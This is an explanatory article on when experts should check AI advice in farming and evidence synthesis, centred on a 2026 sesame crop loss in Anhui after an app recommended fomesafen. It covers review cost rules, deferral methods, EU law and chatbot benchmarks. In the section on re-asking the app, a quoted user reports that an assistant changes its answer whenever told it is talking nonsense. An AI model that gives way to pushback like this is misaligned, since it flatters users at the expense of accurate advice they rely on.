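# Expert verification of AI advice in science and agriculture

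## What expert verification of machine advice means

Expert verification of AI advice means that a qualified person checks what an AI system recommends, and can approve, change or reject it, before anyone relies on it. Farmers now ask chatbots which herbicide to spray, and researchers use similar software to extract figures from papers and propose findings. People in both fields now routinely have to decide who checks the output and when. A loss of sesame in eastern China in the summer of 2026 is an often-repeated example of advice that nobody checked.

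On 10 July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, who grows sesame at Chuzhou in Anhui province, asked an AI app how to deal with the weeds and insects in his crop. The fullest account, from the Chinese outlet Litchi News, is reproduced in full in 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026). The app produced a complete plan for spraying by drone, with two herbicides (haloxyfop-P-methyl and fomesafen) and two insecticides (thiamethoxam and an emamectin salt). Wu sprayed all 150 mu (10 hectares, or about 25 acres). By the next day the sesame was dying faster than the weeds.

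Haloxyfop kills grasses and spares broadleaf plants, while fomesafen kills broadleaf weeds. Fomesafen blocks an enzyme needed to make chlorophyll, so an unfinished pigment builds up in the leaf. In sunlight, that pigment generates a reactive form of oxygen that destroys the cell membranes. Soybean is a broadleaf plant too, but it breaks fomesafen down fast enough to survive. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* cites a US Department of Agriculture list that classes sesame as broadleaf, but sesame has no such protection. Besides using the wrong chemical, the farmer made a mistake by spraying it with a drone. Farm technicians told Litchi News that some other crops can tolerate fomesafen if the farmer aims it at the weeds, but that spraying it over a whole field will kill the crop.

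The two herbicides make a sensible pair for soybean, so the app may have put a soybean mixture under a sesame heading, but nobody has shown that it did. The company's customer service told Litchi News that the app has no knowledge base of its own and assembles public information from the web, and that staff would look for the page the advice came from.

Wu's question was also harder than it looks. 刘, 赵 and colleagues (2024), in *我国芝麻田杂草防控现状及建议*, surveyed China's sesame areas and found 86 weed species and only 15 herbicides in use. Broadleaf weeds were a general problem, and there was a severe shortage of usable products. A careful agronomist might have had no whole-field spray to offer him against broadleaf weeds, so this was a bad question to put to software that nearly always returns a plan.

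He had used the app for more than a year, asking when to fertilise and when to spray, and because the replies had seemed sound, he went from half-believing the app to following it entirely. His trust had some basis, since a good record is evidence. But a fertiliser date that is a week off does little harm, and a farmer may never notice it, so a year of such answers is weak evidence that the app will choose the right herbicide. The presentation may also have persuaded him, even though wrong answers are laid out the same way as right ones. HK01's *豆包對低認知人群有權威性？* relays an explanation from the makers of Doubao, a popular Chinese assistant, that older users take its answers as authoritative because the layout is tidy and the tone certain.

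A line of small print at the top of Wu's conversation warned that AI output may be wrong and that users should verify it. Wu told the reporter that he had never noticed it, and that a single reminder with the plan itself would have saved him. The warning was accurate, but it had also appeared above every good answer of the past year, so it could not show whether this one was wrong. It did not single out the fomesafen or name anyone who could check it.

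The sourcing for this account is weak. Almost all coverage of the loss goes back to a single Litchi News report, which 新快报's *农户按AI给的办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026) had reposted by 1 August. The Litchi report doesn't mention a dose, the crop's value or a field inspection. IBTimes UK's *Farmer Follows AI App's Pesticide Advice* reports that technicians inspected the field and puts the loss at $22,200. 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) names the app as Doubao, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the product or the model.

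Coverage of the chemicals was less accurate. Tom's Hardware, working from a machine translation of a Taiwanese outlet's report, printed "flusulfasulfaether", which is not a herbicide. TechSpot then interpreted the word as flufenacet, which is a real herbicide but the wrong one. The OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with a machine-written summary, changed 150 mu to 150 acres, making the field six times too large. Apparently nobody qualified had checked these texts, so a reader trying to learn from Wu's mistake could have come away with the wrong chemical and acreage.

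Even if the Litchi account is right in every detail, it shows only one way to fail. An app recommends a chemical that kills the crop, no one reads the warning, and no one who knows herbicides sees the plan before the drone takes off. The account cannot show how often this happens, because newspapers do not report on sesame that survives. Estimating the frequency would require knowing how many farmers asked about sesame that July and what happened to their fields.

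Wu's history does not give an error rate either. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026) describes him as asking for advice daily. If that meant 365 answers in a year, one disaster would be about 0.3 percent of them, but nobody has checked how many of the other 364 were slightly wrong. The case also does not prove that an expert would have caught the error. The technicians spoke after the crop had died and the product responsible had been named, which is an easier task than spotting one bad product in a list of four.

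### What counts as a check

Decision support is software that recommends an action or conclusion, which a person may follow. Wu's app was decision support, and so is a program that reads a hundred field trials and proposes an average effect on yield. Machine-only advice is a recommendation that reaches its user without a qualified person having checked it. In expert verification, a qualified person checks the output and can approve, change or reject it before anyone relies on it. Several weaker practices are also called expert verification.

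A disclaimer doesn't check whether advice is correct; at most, it changes who bears the consequences. Doubao's user agreement describes the output as reference material and makes users responsible for the results of acting on it, according to 林's *《網上熱搜》AI未開始滅人類，人類個腦先跪低？*, a report on a man in Zhejiang who is suing over a burial date the assistant recommended. In the sesame case, where the recommendation was wrong, a lawyer quoted in OKdiario's *Un agricultor pierde 10 hectáreas de sésamo* thought liability would depend on the platform's warnings, what the seller told Wu and whether Wu read the product instructions.

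Users can catch bad advice by checking it themselves. China's official label database lists fomesafen as registered for broadleaf weeds in soybean fields and carries a warning about sensitive crops, as OKdiario notes. A farmer who looked it up would have had good reason to stop, but he would first have had to suspect that product.

Asking the app again is a weaker check still, because its answers shift too easily to confirm each other. Wu asked again after the damage, and the reply correctly named fomesafen as the cause. The same question a day earlier might have saved the crop. But the man in Zhejiang also asked more than once, and the assistant first recommended 19 April for the burial and later called it an unlucky day. One user whom 林 quotes says that the assistant changes its answer as soon as he tells it that it is talking nonsense.

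Approval is not expert verification if the person approving lacks the knowledge or time to check the advice. A drone pilot who doesn't know herbicides can sign a spray plan but can't judge whether it is right. A technician with one hour to review 200 plans has 18 seconds for each, which is enough to see that a plan looks complete but not to compare four products with a crop. The checker's expertise must also fit the question, so an agronomist is the wrong person to approve a statistical analysis of gene activity. Even a qualified checker with enough time may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less scrutiny than the evidence calls for.

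Qualified help was available in Anhui. The province runs a free farm-advice hotline, 12316. In remarks carried by 百姓关注 after the loss, hotline staff told a local news service that technicians answer questions about pesticide choice, township officers will visit fields, and county centres examine difficult cases of crop damage. As far as the reports show, the app's plan did not refer Wu to any of these services.

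### Five places for the check

An organisation that wants an expert involved has to decide where the expert sits.

Specialists can approve the source content beforehand and limit the software to it. Green Shield, a Chinese crop-protection model that AgroSpectrum Asia describes, checks its recommendations against the national pesticide register before issuing them. If that check covers the crop as well as the product, it would have stopped a recommendation of fomesafen for sesame without anyone reading Wu's question. This approach depends heavily on the quality of the source material. City University of Hong Kong's *AI for farmers* presents a chatbot that answers from a database of all pesticides sold in China, but a language model extracted the entries from the pesticide manuals. Unless a person compared the entries with the manuals, any extraction errors would enter the database as approved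 fact.

An expert can instead review every answer. For example, an extension officer (a trained agricultural adviser) reads each drafted reply before it goes to the farmer's phone. Most people picture this arrangement when they hear "human in the loop". It takes the most expert time, and the farmer has to wait for the officer's review.

Escalation means sending selected cases to an expert instead of answering them automatically. A diagnostic service might diagnose leaf rust from clear photographs at once and send blurred or unusual ones to a plant pathologist. The rule for selecting cases is critical because the pathologist never sees errors in the cases that are answered automatically. Wu's plan was fluent and complete, so a rule that escalated only tentative answers could well have missed it.

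Sampling checks replies after they have been sent. An agronomist might read 50 of last month's 5,000 replies and report that the herbicide answers are poor. The farmers who received those replies have already sprayed, so sampling protects only later farmers and is not expert verification in the strict sense given above. It does provide an estimate of how often the machine is wrong, which is hard to get any other way once a service is running.

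Finally, an expert can check where the outputs of two programs differ. For example, both programs extract the same soil measurements from a paper, and a soil scientist resolves any differences. This gives the scientist only a short list of values to check, but the list omits errors that the programs share. Programs that learned from the same web pages may well share errors.

### Counting the errors

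In an invented example, a reviewer reads all 1,000 answers in a batch from a crop-advice service. Scoring the batch requires a reference standard, the answer treated as correct for each question. For a pesticide question, it might be the official register. By that standard, 100 answers are wrong, and the reviewer notices and corrects 70 of them. Of the 900 right answers, the reviewer mistakenly changes 18 into wrong ones and rewords another 112 without altering the advice.

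| Rate | What it counts | In the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Base error rate | machine outputs that are wrong before anyone checks | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Catch rate | wrong outputs that the checker notices and corrects | 70 of 100, or 70% |
| Overcorrection rate | right outputs that the checker wrongly changes or rejects | 18 of 900, or 2% |
| Residual error rate | outputs still wrong after the check, new errors included | 30 + 18 = 48 of 1,000, or 4.8% |
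| Edit rate | outputs that the reviewer changes, whether or not they were wrong | 70 + 18 + 112 = 200 of 1,000, or 20% |

If every overcorrection counts as a new wrong answer, the residual error rate is *b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)*o*, where *b* is the base error rate, *c* is the catch rate and *o* is the overcorrection rate. A reviewer who rejects a right answer and sends nothing leaves the farmer without advice, which is a different kind of harm.

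The base error rate measures how often the machine is wrong, and the catch rate measures how many of those errors the checker notices, so one can't be inferred from the other. If a chatbot gets 10 percent of herbicide questions wrong, an agronomist might notice 90 of every 100 errors or only 20. The edit rate is the easiest of the three for an advisory service to get from its own records, but it is a poor guide to the other two. In the batch, the reviewer changed twice as many answers as were wrong to begin with. A low edit rate could come from a tired reviewer who let nearly everything through or from a good reviewer checking an excellent machine. The records also don't show the 30 errors the reviewer missed.

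The value of a check also depends on how accurate the machine is. If the same reviewer checks a better machine, with 20 wrong answers in 1,000, then at the same rates the reviewer corrects 14 of them, leaves 6, and makes about 20 of the 980 right answers wrong. The check raises the number of errors from 20 to about 26.

All five rates count answers without weighing how much harm a wrong one does. A planting date that is a few days off counts as one error, and so does a herbicide recommendation that kills 10 hectares of crops. A service could halve its residual error rate by fixing minor errors and still send out another harmful plan like the fomesafen one.

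### Necessary for what?

People who agree that expert verification is "necessary" may be making quite different claims. The strictest is that every answer needs a check. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* makes this claim: "All material produced by an AI should be verified". Wu asked about something most days, so he would have had to call the hotline most days, and he might as well have called without using the app. The claim also assumes that checking always helps, but the batch with 20 errors shows that it need not.

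A much looser claim is that an expert must be involved somewhere in the system. IBTimes UK's *China Farmer Reportedly Loses Nearly 25 Acres of Sesame* cites research that calls human oversight and local expertise essential safeguards for AI tools on farms. This is hard to object to, partly because so many arrangements would satisfy it. Examples include a register check before an answer goes out and a monthly review of sampled answers, which would have come too late to help Wu.

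The middle position is that some classes of answer need a check and others don't. The Anhui news service that called the hotline said a technician must confirm any use of pesticides, herbicides or growth regulators, while AI can serve as a first reference. This position fits the Chuzhou case best. The spraying was irreversible, it covered the whole crop at once, and the right answer depended on which plants tolerate the product, which a technician could look up. But one ruined field isn't enough evidence to decide which classes of answer need a check. That requires base error rates for each class of question and the rates at which checkers catch those errors.

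## When a recommendation should go to an expert

A service with known error rates can work out which recommendations are worth an expert's time by comparing the expected loss with and without a check. If *p* is the base error rate for one class of question and *L* is the loss when a farmer follows wrong advice, the expected loss per unchecked recommendation is *pL*.

Now add a reviewer with catch rate *c*. Some wrong advice still gets through, and the expected loss from it is *p*(1 − *c*)*L*. The reviewer also spoils some right advice. If *f* is the overcorrection rate and *M* is the loss from each spoiled recommendation, that adds (1 − *p*)*fM*. The review itself costs *k*, which covers the reviewer's time and whatever the farmer loses by waiting. Review pays when these three amounts together come to less than *pL*, which simplifies to:

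*p* · *c* · *L* > *k* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *M*

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the damage the reviewer does.

The table below applies the rule to two invented cases. In both, the machine is wrong 5 percent of the time. The reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, wrongly overrules 2 percent of the right answers and costs $30 per case. A wrong herbicide mixture costs $20,000, close to the $22,200 that IBTimes UK reported for Wu's field. Overruling a right mixture costs $500 because the farmer sprays late. A wrong sowing depth costs $100, whether the machine or the reviewer made the mistake.

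| | Herbicide mixture | Sowing-depth tip |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented, *pcL* | 800 | 4 |
| Cost of review and spoiled advice, *k* + (1 − *p*)*fM* | 39.5 | 31.9 |
| Does review pay? | Yes | No |
| Base error rate above which review pays | 0.25% | 39% |

The last row comes from solving the rule for *p*, which gives (*k* + *fM*)/(*cL* + *fM*).

Reviewing the herbicide mixture saves about twenty times what it costs. It would still be worthwhile if the reviewer caught only 5 percent of the errors, or if delay raised the cost of a review to 700, so the decision doesn't require precise rates. The sowing-depth tip is just as clearly not worth reviewing, since even a perfect reviewer would save only 5 per tip and would cost 30.

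An expert review can be worth its cost and still leave the advice dangerous. After the review, one herbicide plan in 100 still has an error that the reviewer missed. The expected loss from these errors is 200 per plan, several times the cost of the review. A second reviewer could also be worth the cost if they caught errors that the first one tends to miss.

The rule needs separate figures for each class of question. Suppose a service gets 10 herbicide questions and 90 about sowing depth. Reviewing only the 10 herbicide answers saves a net 7,600 or so, while reviewing all 100 saves about 5,100. A manager who looked only at the total for all 100 would see a saving and wrongly conclude that every answer should be reviewed.

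The rule also adds up losses regardless of who bears them, but in practice the service pays *k* and the farmer bears *L*. A company whose user agreement makes users responsible for the consequences, as Doubao's does, gains little from reviewing a herbicide plan, even though the company and the farmer together would gain a lot. So much advice may reach farmers unchecked because of this split more than because of doubts about whether checking works.

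### When checking adds errors

The same quantities give the error rate as well as the losses. The error rate after review is *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*. For the reviewer in the table, this is 1.0 percent plus 1.9 percent, or 2.9 percent, compared with 5 percent before review. The reviewer introduced about two thirds of the remaining errors.

Review reduces the number of errors only if *pc*, the rate at which the reviewer removes errors, is larger than (1 − *p*)*f*, the rate at which they add them. The break-even point is *p* = *f*/(*c* + *f*), or 0.02/0.82, which is about 2.4 percent. If the machine is wrong less often than that, the same reviewer adds more errors than they remove. In the earlier batch, the machine gave 20 wrong answers in 1,000, or 2 percent, which was below that batch's break-even point of 2.8 percent.

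The break-even point depends mostly on overcorrection, which is how often reviewers change right answers. Raising the catch rate from 80 to 100 percent lowers the break-even point only from 2.4 to 2.0 percent, while cutting overcorrection from 2 to 0.5 percent lowers it to 0.6 percent. As machines improve, a service should probably worry more about overcorrection. Requiring reviewers to cite the register entry or label that justifies each change might reduce it.

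A check below the break-even point can still be worth making. Suppose the herbicide software improves and only 1 percent of its plans are wrong. Review would then raise the error rate to about 2.2 percent, but it would prevent a loss of 160 per plan at a cost of about 40, because the mistakes it removes cost 20,000 each and the ones it adds cost 500.

This works only if the reviewer's mistakes do little damage. If a reviewer replaces a safe product with one that kills the crop, the damage is 20,000. With losses that large, the review costs 426 per plan and is no longer worth doing. There is a case for letting a hurried reviewer reject a spray plan but not substitute another product. The farmer then has to wait or ask elsewhere, which causes some loss, but the reviewer can't ruin the field.

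### Sending the doubtful cases

So far *p* has been an average over a class of questions. Many programs also produce a score for each answer. If the score is the true probability that the answer is right, a service can apply the rule to each answer separately.

The classic approach is the reject option, which Chow set out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. The program may abstain from classifying a case, but each abstention carries a fixed penalty. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises the best strategy as abstaining whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds that penalty.

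If *q* is the probability that an answer is right, the program should abstain when (1 − *q*)*L* > *k*. This is the decision rule above, assuming the expert catches every error and never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. With the invented numbers, the service could send out a sowing-depth tip at 70 percent confidence, but advice on a herbicide mixture only at 99.85 percent. A stricter threshold lets fewer errors through and sends more cases to the expert.

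Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving*, which tested the idea on remote-sensing images, finds that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds should help if a program overrates all its soybean answers, but they can't help with a single sesame answer that happens to have a high score.

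Confident but unreliable predictions are common enough to matter. Ding, Luo and Luo, in *Leveraging conformal prediction to annotate enzyme function space with limited false positives*, warn that a prediction with a score of 0.95 may still be unreliable if the model gives very high scores most of the time. They expect the problem to be worst in cases unlike the training data, where a human expert might sense that a prediction is doubtful but the model's output doesn't show it. Advice on a minor crop such as sesame may well be such a case.

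If the selection rule sends the reviewer only a share *s* of the wrong answers, the catch rate for the whole service falls to *s* · *c*. The next table uses the same invented reviewer on 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. It compares reviewing all 1,000 with reviewing only the 100 lowest-scoring answers.

| Arrangement | Wrong answers the reviewer sees | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 50 |
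| Review all 1,000 | 50 | 29 |
| Review the lowest 100, informative scores | 30 | 27 |
| Review the lowest 100, uninformative scores | 5 | 48 |

When confidence scores are informative, the service does a tenth of the work and is left with slightly fewer errors than if it had reviewed everything, because the reviewer has fewer chances to make a correct answer wrong. However, 20 errors with high confidence scores reach farmers unreviewed. If those are the errors that kill crops, reviewing everything would have been better. When the scores are uninformative, using them to choose 100 answers for review is no better than choosing at random.

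A service that finds 30 wrong answers among the lowest 100 would still have to sample the other 900 separately to learn how many of those are wrong.

### Asking whether the expert would do better

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every case passed to an expert, but experts are better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under the reject option, the program would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the program's uncertain answer.

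Madras and colleagues propose an alternative called learning to defer, which trains the program on the combined results of its own decisions and the expert's. The penalty for deferring a case is the expert's loss on that case, whereas the reject option applies the same penalty to every case the program passes to the expert. They prove that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the expert's loss is constant.

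In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derive the best possible rule for deferring when every mistake counts equally. The program should defer when *q* ≤ *e*, where *q* is the program's probability of getting this case right and *e* is the expert's. Mozannar and Sontag also allow for a charge, *k*, for each consultation. If a mistake costs *L* whoever makes it, the program should defer when (*e* − *q*)*L* > *k*. With the invented numbers, a sowing-depth question should go to an agronomist only if the agronomist is over 30 percentage points more likely than the program to be right. For a herbicide mixture, the threshold is 0.15 of a percentage point.

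A service could estimate *q* and *e* with two separate models and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag show with a constructed example why this can go wrong. The data contain two groups, and the expert handles the larger one perfectly. A simple classifier trained on all the data fits neither group. If its training had accounted for which cases the expert would take, it could have fit the smaller group correctly.

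Their solution is to train the classifier and the deferral rule together, with "defer" as one more possible label. For each training case, the procedure raises the score of the right label, and if the expert was right it also raises the score of "defer". In symbols, the loss for one case is:

−log *s*(right label) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] · log *s*("defer")

Here *s* is the model's score for a label, scaled so that all the scores add up to 1. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss leads to the best rule if the model can take any form, which real models can't. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that later loss functions built on theirs don't guarantee that training will find a perfect solution whenever the chosen type of model contains one. The paper aims to provide this guarantee for several experts at once. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*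 (2025) adds a budget, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) considers experts who change over time, which is closer to how a staffed hotline works.

Neither of the two founding papers tested its method in agriculture. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers (one accurate, one biased and one inconsistent) because real decision data were hard to obtain, and report that deferring improved accuracy or fairness. Mozannar and Sontag used standard image sets, offensive-language detection and chest X-rays, with synthetic experts for the X-rays. To use the method, an advisory service would need a record of past questions with both the agronomist's answer and the correct answer to each, and it usually lacks the correct answers.

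Deferral also differs from expert verification because in deferral the expert decides the case without first seeing the machine's answer. An agronomist who would have chosen the right herbicide unaided may still approve a wrong one the machine suggests, so *e* is not the rate at which experts catch the machine's errors and may be much higher. A service that shows its experts the machine's suggestion is therefore using the wrong number if it estimates *e* from their unaided answers.

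### Setting a threshold from a graded sample

Conformal prediction can handle unreliable scores, including scores that are not true probabilities. It runs a finished model on a calibration set (cases with known answers that the model has not seen in training) and finds how high a score must be for the error rate to be acceptable.

Ding and colleagues apply this to enzymes. Their program predicts which chemical reactions a protein speeds up, and laboratory work then tests the predictions. The user sets a limit on the false discovery rate, which is the share of a protein's predicted reactions that are wrong, averaged over proteins. The procedure starts with the strictest of 100 possible thresholds and moves to looser ones for as long as a statistical test on the calibration set shows that the rate is within the limit. The test allows a 10 percent chance that the rate exceeds the limit.

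Whether a threshold passes depends heavily on the size of the calibration set. The test calculates exp(−2*n*(α − *R*)²), where *n* is the number of calibration cases, *R* is the error rate observed among them, and α is the highest acceptable error rate. A threshold passes if the result is 0.1 or less. Suppose a crop-advice service wants at most 10 percent of its released answers to be wrong, and finds 6 percent wrong in calibration. With 100 graded answers the result is 0.73 and the threshold fails, but with 1,000 it is 0.04 and the threshold passes. At that error rate, the service would need about 720 answers to pass, each graded by someone competent.

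On the enzyme data, the observed false discovery rate stayed below every limit that Ding and colleagues tried. When they set the limit at 10 percent, about 90 percent of the predicted functions were right. Setting a threshold this way is much better justified than picking 0.5 or 0.95 because it sounds safe, but the guarantee has two weaknesses that matter on a farm.

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. A service that calibrated on questions from soybean growers in spring has no guarantee for sesame in July. The guarantee is also an average, so a service could meet a 5 percent error limit with 950 right answers about soybean and 50 wrong ones about sesame. Ding and colleagues saw this problem and separately checked proteins unlike those in the training set, for which they report that the limit still held. A farm service would need to check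 each crop separately, and it will have the fewest graded answers for minor crops.

Ding and colleagues also use the threshold in the opposite way from a farm service. Laboratory tests are expensive, so researchers test only the predictions with the highest scores. A farm service would release the answers with high scores and send the others to an agronomist. When a high-scoring prediction is wrong, researchers waste an experiment but discover the error, whereas a farmer sprays a crop based on wrong advice that no expert has checked.

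### Sorting by topic

The simplest rule is to select recommendations for expert review by subject, regardless of the machine's confidence. The Anhui news service's advice was a rule of this kind, and under it Wu's plan would have gone to a technician even if the app's confidence was high.

Topic rules work because losses differ much more between topics than error rates do. In the worked example, a wrong herbicide costs 200 times as much as a wrong sowing depth, and reviewing the herbicide advice is worth its cost at any base error rate above 0.25 percent. A service can therefore decide to send herbicide plans to an expert without knowing its exact error rate, as long as it doubts that it gets 399 out of 400 right.

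However, the rule has to recognise the topic, which may not be clear from the question. Someone who asks how to save yellowing sesame hasn't mentioned a pesticide, but the answer may recommend one. It is safer to test the answer than the question, and to hold back any reply that names a registered product. The rule could also overload the experts, since a large share of questions in the growing season may be about pests. If the experts can't keep up, the delay raises *k*, and rushed checks probably lower *c*.

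It seems sensible to screen farm advice by topic first and confidence second, because confidence scores are the weakest part of the system and shouldn't be the only protection against the most damaging errors. Advice about products that can kill a crop or poison someone should go to an expert regardless of its score. A calibrated confidence threshold can then determine which of the remaining recommendations need expert review.

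### What the law asks of pesticide advisers

European pesticide law mostly requires checks on people and seldom on their recommendations. *Directive 2009/128/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), which has since been amended, requires member states to set up training and certificates for professional users, distributors and advisers. It defines an adviser as "any person who has acquired adequate knowledge" and who advises on pest management professionally or as a commercial service. A chatbot is not a person and can't hold a certificate. It is less clear whether the company behind it counts as an adviser, because the directive's definition of a distributor mentions legal persons but its definition of an adviser does not.

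The directive also requires distributors to have certified staff available at the point of sale to tell customers about use, risks and safety. Only certificate holders may buy pesticides approved for professional use. Under these rules, a farmer in Wu's position would have needed training before he could buy a professional product, and he could have questioned certified staff in the shop. But the rules on training and sales don't require him to show anyone his plan or the seller to ask for it.

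The rules on aerial spraying come closest to expert verification. The directive tells member states to ban it and allows exceptions only if the state has specifically approved the product for aerial use, the operator has a certificate, and the user submits an application plan to the authority for approval. Each request to spray under that plan must give the provisional time, the amounts and the type of pesticide. An official who knew herbicides would have had ample opportunity to notice that someone planned to spray fomesafen on sesame.

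Even here, the directive has two gaps. It defines aerial spraying as application from an aircraft, "plane or helicopter", so it is arguable whether small drones are covered. It also lets member states treat a spraying request as approved if the authority has not answered in time, so a request can be approved without anyone having read it.

The better-known requirement is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, including by staying alert to automation bias and being able to disregard or override the output. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, but not advice to farmers. AI that serves as a safety component in regulated machinery can also qualify as high-risk, but a chatbot that recommends a spray doesn't obviously fit that category. The high-risk duties had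 not begun to apply by October 2026. Even for systems on the list, Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to intervene, and it does not generally require an expert to approve each answer.

### What review authors have to show

Research has no equivalent of the pesticide certificate, but the publishers of systematic reviews (studies that collect all the evidence on a question by a fixed method) have agreed on a position. In *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), four organisations support RAISE, a set of recommendations on the responsible use of AI in this kind of work. They include Cochrane, which covers health, and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence.

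Under the statement, authors remain responsible for everything in the review, and humans should oversee any use of AI. Authors must be able to show that a tool won't make the review less rigorous, and must report any use in which the AI makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible or what its results were. They generally don't need to report using AI to correct spelling. They should also consider who will use the review and how much risk of error in its findings those users can tolerate, which amounts to estimating *L* before deciding how much checking to do.

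"Human oversight" is a looser requirement than expert verification. Flemyng (2026), in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, explains that authors meet the requirement for oversight by taking responsibility, justifying the tool and reporting its use. They need not have read every output.

Review authors' obligations depend on the tool and the task. RAISE has five grades, which range from acceptable use with a brief justification, through human verification and validation within the review, to exploratory use only and rejection. Flemyng gives the current recommendation for all tools based on large language models as "proceed with mitigations", which means that review authors have to verify the outputs or validate the tool within their review.

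Flemyng and Lenkewitz's *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means checking that the outputs are correct, and the paper assigns it to tasks such as drafting text, framing the question or translating a search query. Validation means testing whether the tool performs well enough on the particular review, and the paper assigns it to screening studies, extracting data and assessing quality. So under RAISE, people check the output directly when there is little of it and measure the error rate when there is a lot. This makes sense because a person can easily read one search query, while a review may involve thousands of screening decisions.

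In one worked example, a team works under time pressure to keep a review of public health measures against the effects of climate change up to date for national policymakers. If an AI tool performs well enough, it may select which abstracts to keep, with disagreements flagged and every decision open to audit. Otherwise, it may only make suggestions, and the team decides.

In *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, Flemyng (2025) surveyed 92 people with an interest in evidence synthesis and found support for AI as long as no error affected the findings or conclusions. That is a sensible way to weigh errors, but it is hard to test in advance. A year later, Flemyng wrote that the field still had no agreed standard for how well AI must perform.

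Cochrane had to set thresholds for CESAR, a study that tests AI tools on roughly 15 review updates and drops those that perform badly. The study drops a data extraction tool if it finds less than 92 percent of the data or if more than 3 percent of its output contains major errors. The targets are 97 and 2 percent. A screening tool must find at least 80 percent of the relevant studies, with a target of 95 percent.

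In rapid reviews, a single person often screens the abstracts, and Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimated 13 percent risk that this person wrongly excludes a relevant study. An AI tool would miss a larger share of relevant studies than that if it only met CESAR's minimum, but a smaller share if it reached CESAR's target. Flemyng and colleagues suggest using AI as a second screener in such reviews to check the person's decisions.

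CESAR's limits all apply to the tool's performance or ease of use. In the decision rule, they set a maximum for *p* but no minimum for *c*, the share of the tool's errors that a human checker has to find.

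## How often unreviewed farm advice is wrong

Published error rates for farm advice differ widely, mainly because the studies count different things as errors. One test counted only contradictions of expert advice, and general chatbots contradicted it on about 3 percent of pesticide questions. Another required the right chemical, dose and unit, and the best model failed on more than half of the questions. Models score highest on tests that leave out product choice, which Wu needed help with.

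### The Nature Food study

Tzachor and colleagues published the best-known early test in the journal Nature Food in 2023. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the kind of questions African farmers ask. According to a Reichman University press release, *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises* (2024), the chatbot gave vague pesticide advice on fall armyworm, an insect that attacks maize. It also recommended that cassava growers in Nigeria apply herbicides at a time when they would have damaged the crop. Silverberg (2024), in *For Farmers, Are AI Chatbots Worth the Risk?*, quotes the paper as also finding errors in planting time, seed rate, and the rate and timing of fertiliser.

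Three of the researchers, Koo, Devare and King, give a milder account in *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?* They call the answers about weeds in cassava "not technically inaccurate", but say the advice was too generic about growth stages or recommended materials that small farmers might not be able to afford.

The press release and the researchers may be describing different answers, but one answer could also fit both descriptions. If a chatbot recommends a herbicide without mentioning the growth stage, one grader may call the answer incomplete and another wrong, because a farmer who follows it could spray at the wrong time. None of the three accounts gives the share of answers that were wrong. The study is therefore good evidence that models from 2022 and 2023 made these errors, but weak evidence of how often.

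### Low marks on labels, high marks on textbook questions

*Battle of the Bots*, published by the weed-management network GROW, reports a later test of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Google Gemini and ExtensionBot, a non-profit bot that draws on extension publications. Four weed scientists who work in extension at American universities wrote 24 questions, including some with several steps and some with deliberate mistakes, and graded each answer from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). ChatGPT earned 60 percent of the available points, and the others earned 51 to 56 percent.

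Sixty percent of the points means an average score of 1.8 out of 3, not that 60 percent of the answers were right. A bot could get that average by giving excellent answers 60 percent of the time and poor ones otherwise, or by giving good answers 80 percent of the time and fair ones otherwise. The second bot would be much safer to farm with because it gives no poor answers.

The bots did worst on questions about herbicide labels, where ExtensionBot scored 43 percent and the others 19 to 33 percent. They nearly always left something out or misread the labels' sometimes contradictory wording, though GROW notes that their answers weren't necessarily incorrect. Michael Flessner, one of the testers, thought outdated labels on the web were partly to blame.

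The write-up doesn't specify the model versions or whether the graders knew which bot wrote each answer. They could probably have recognised ExtensionBot anyway, since it was the only one that consistently linked to its sources.

Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, scored above 95 percent for accuracy on *AI-AgriBench*, a set of 416 farming questions from the University of Illinois. Scores were similar on 146 questions taken from documents published after September 2024, so the models probably hadn't just memorised the answers.

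Experts checked this test's questions and reference answers, but three other language models graded the answers, scoring each from 0 to 100. The 95 percent is therefore an average score too, and the developers acknowledge that it doesn't always reflect individual wrong facts in a long answer. A wrong dose in four otherwise sound paragraphs might lower a model's score by only a few points.

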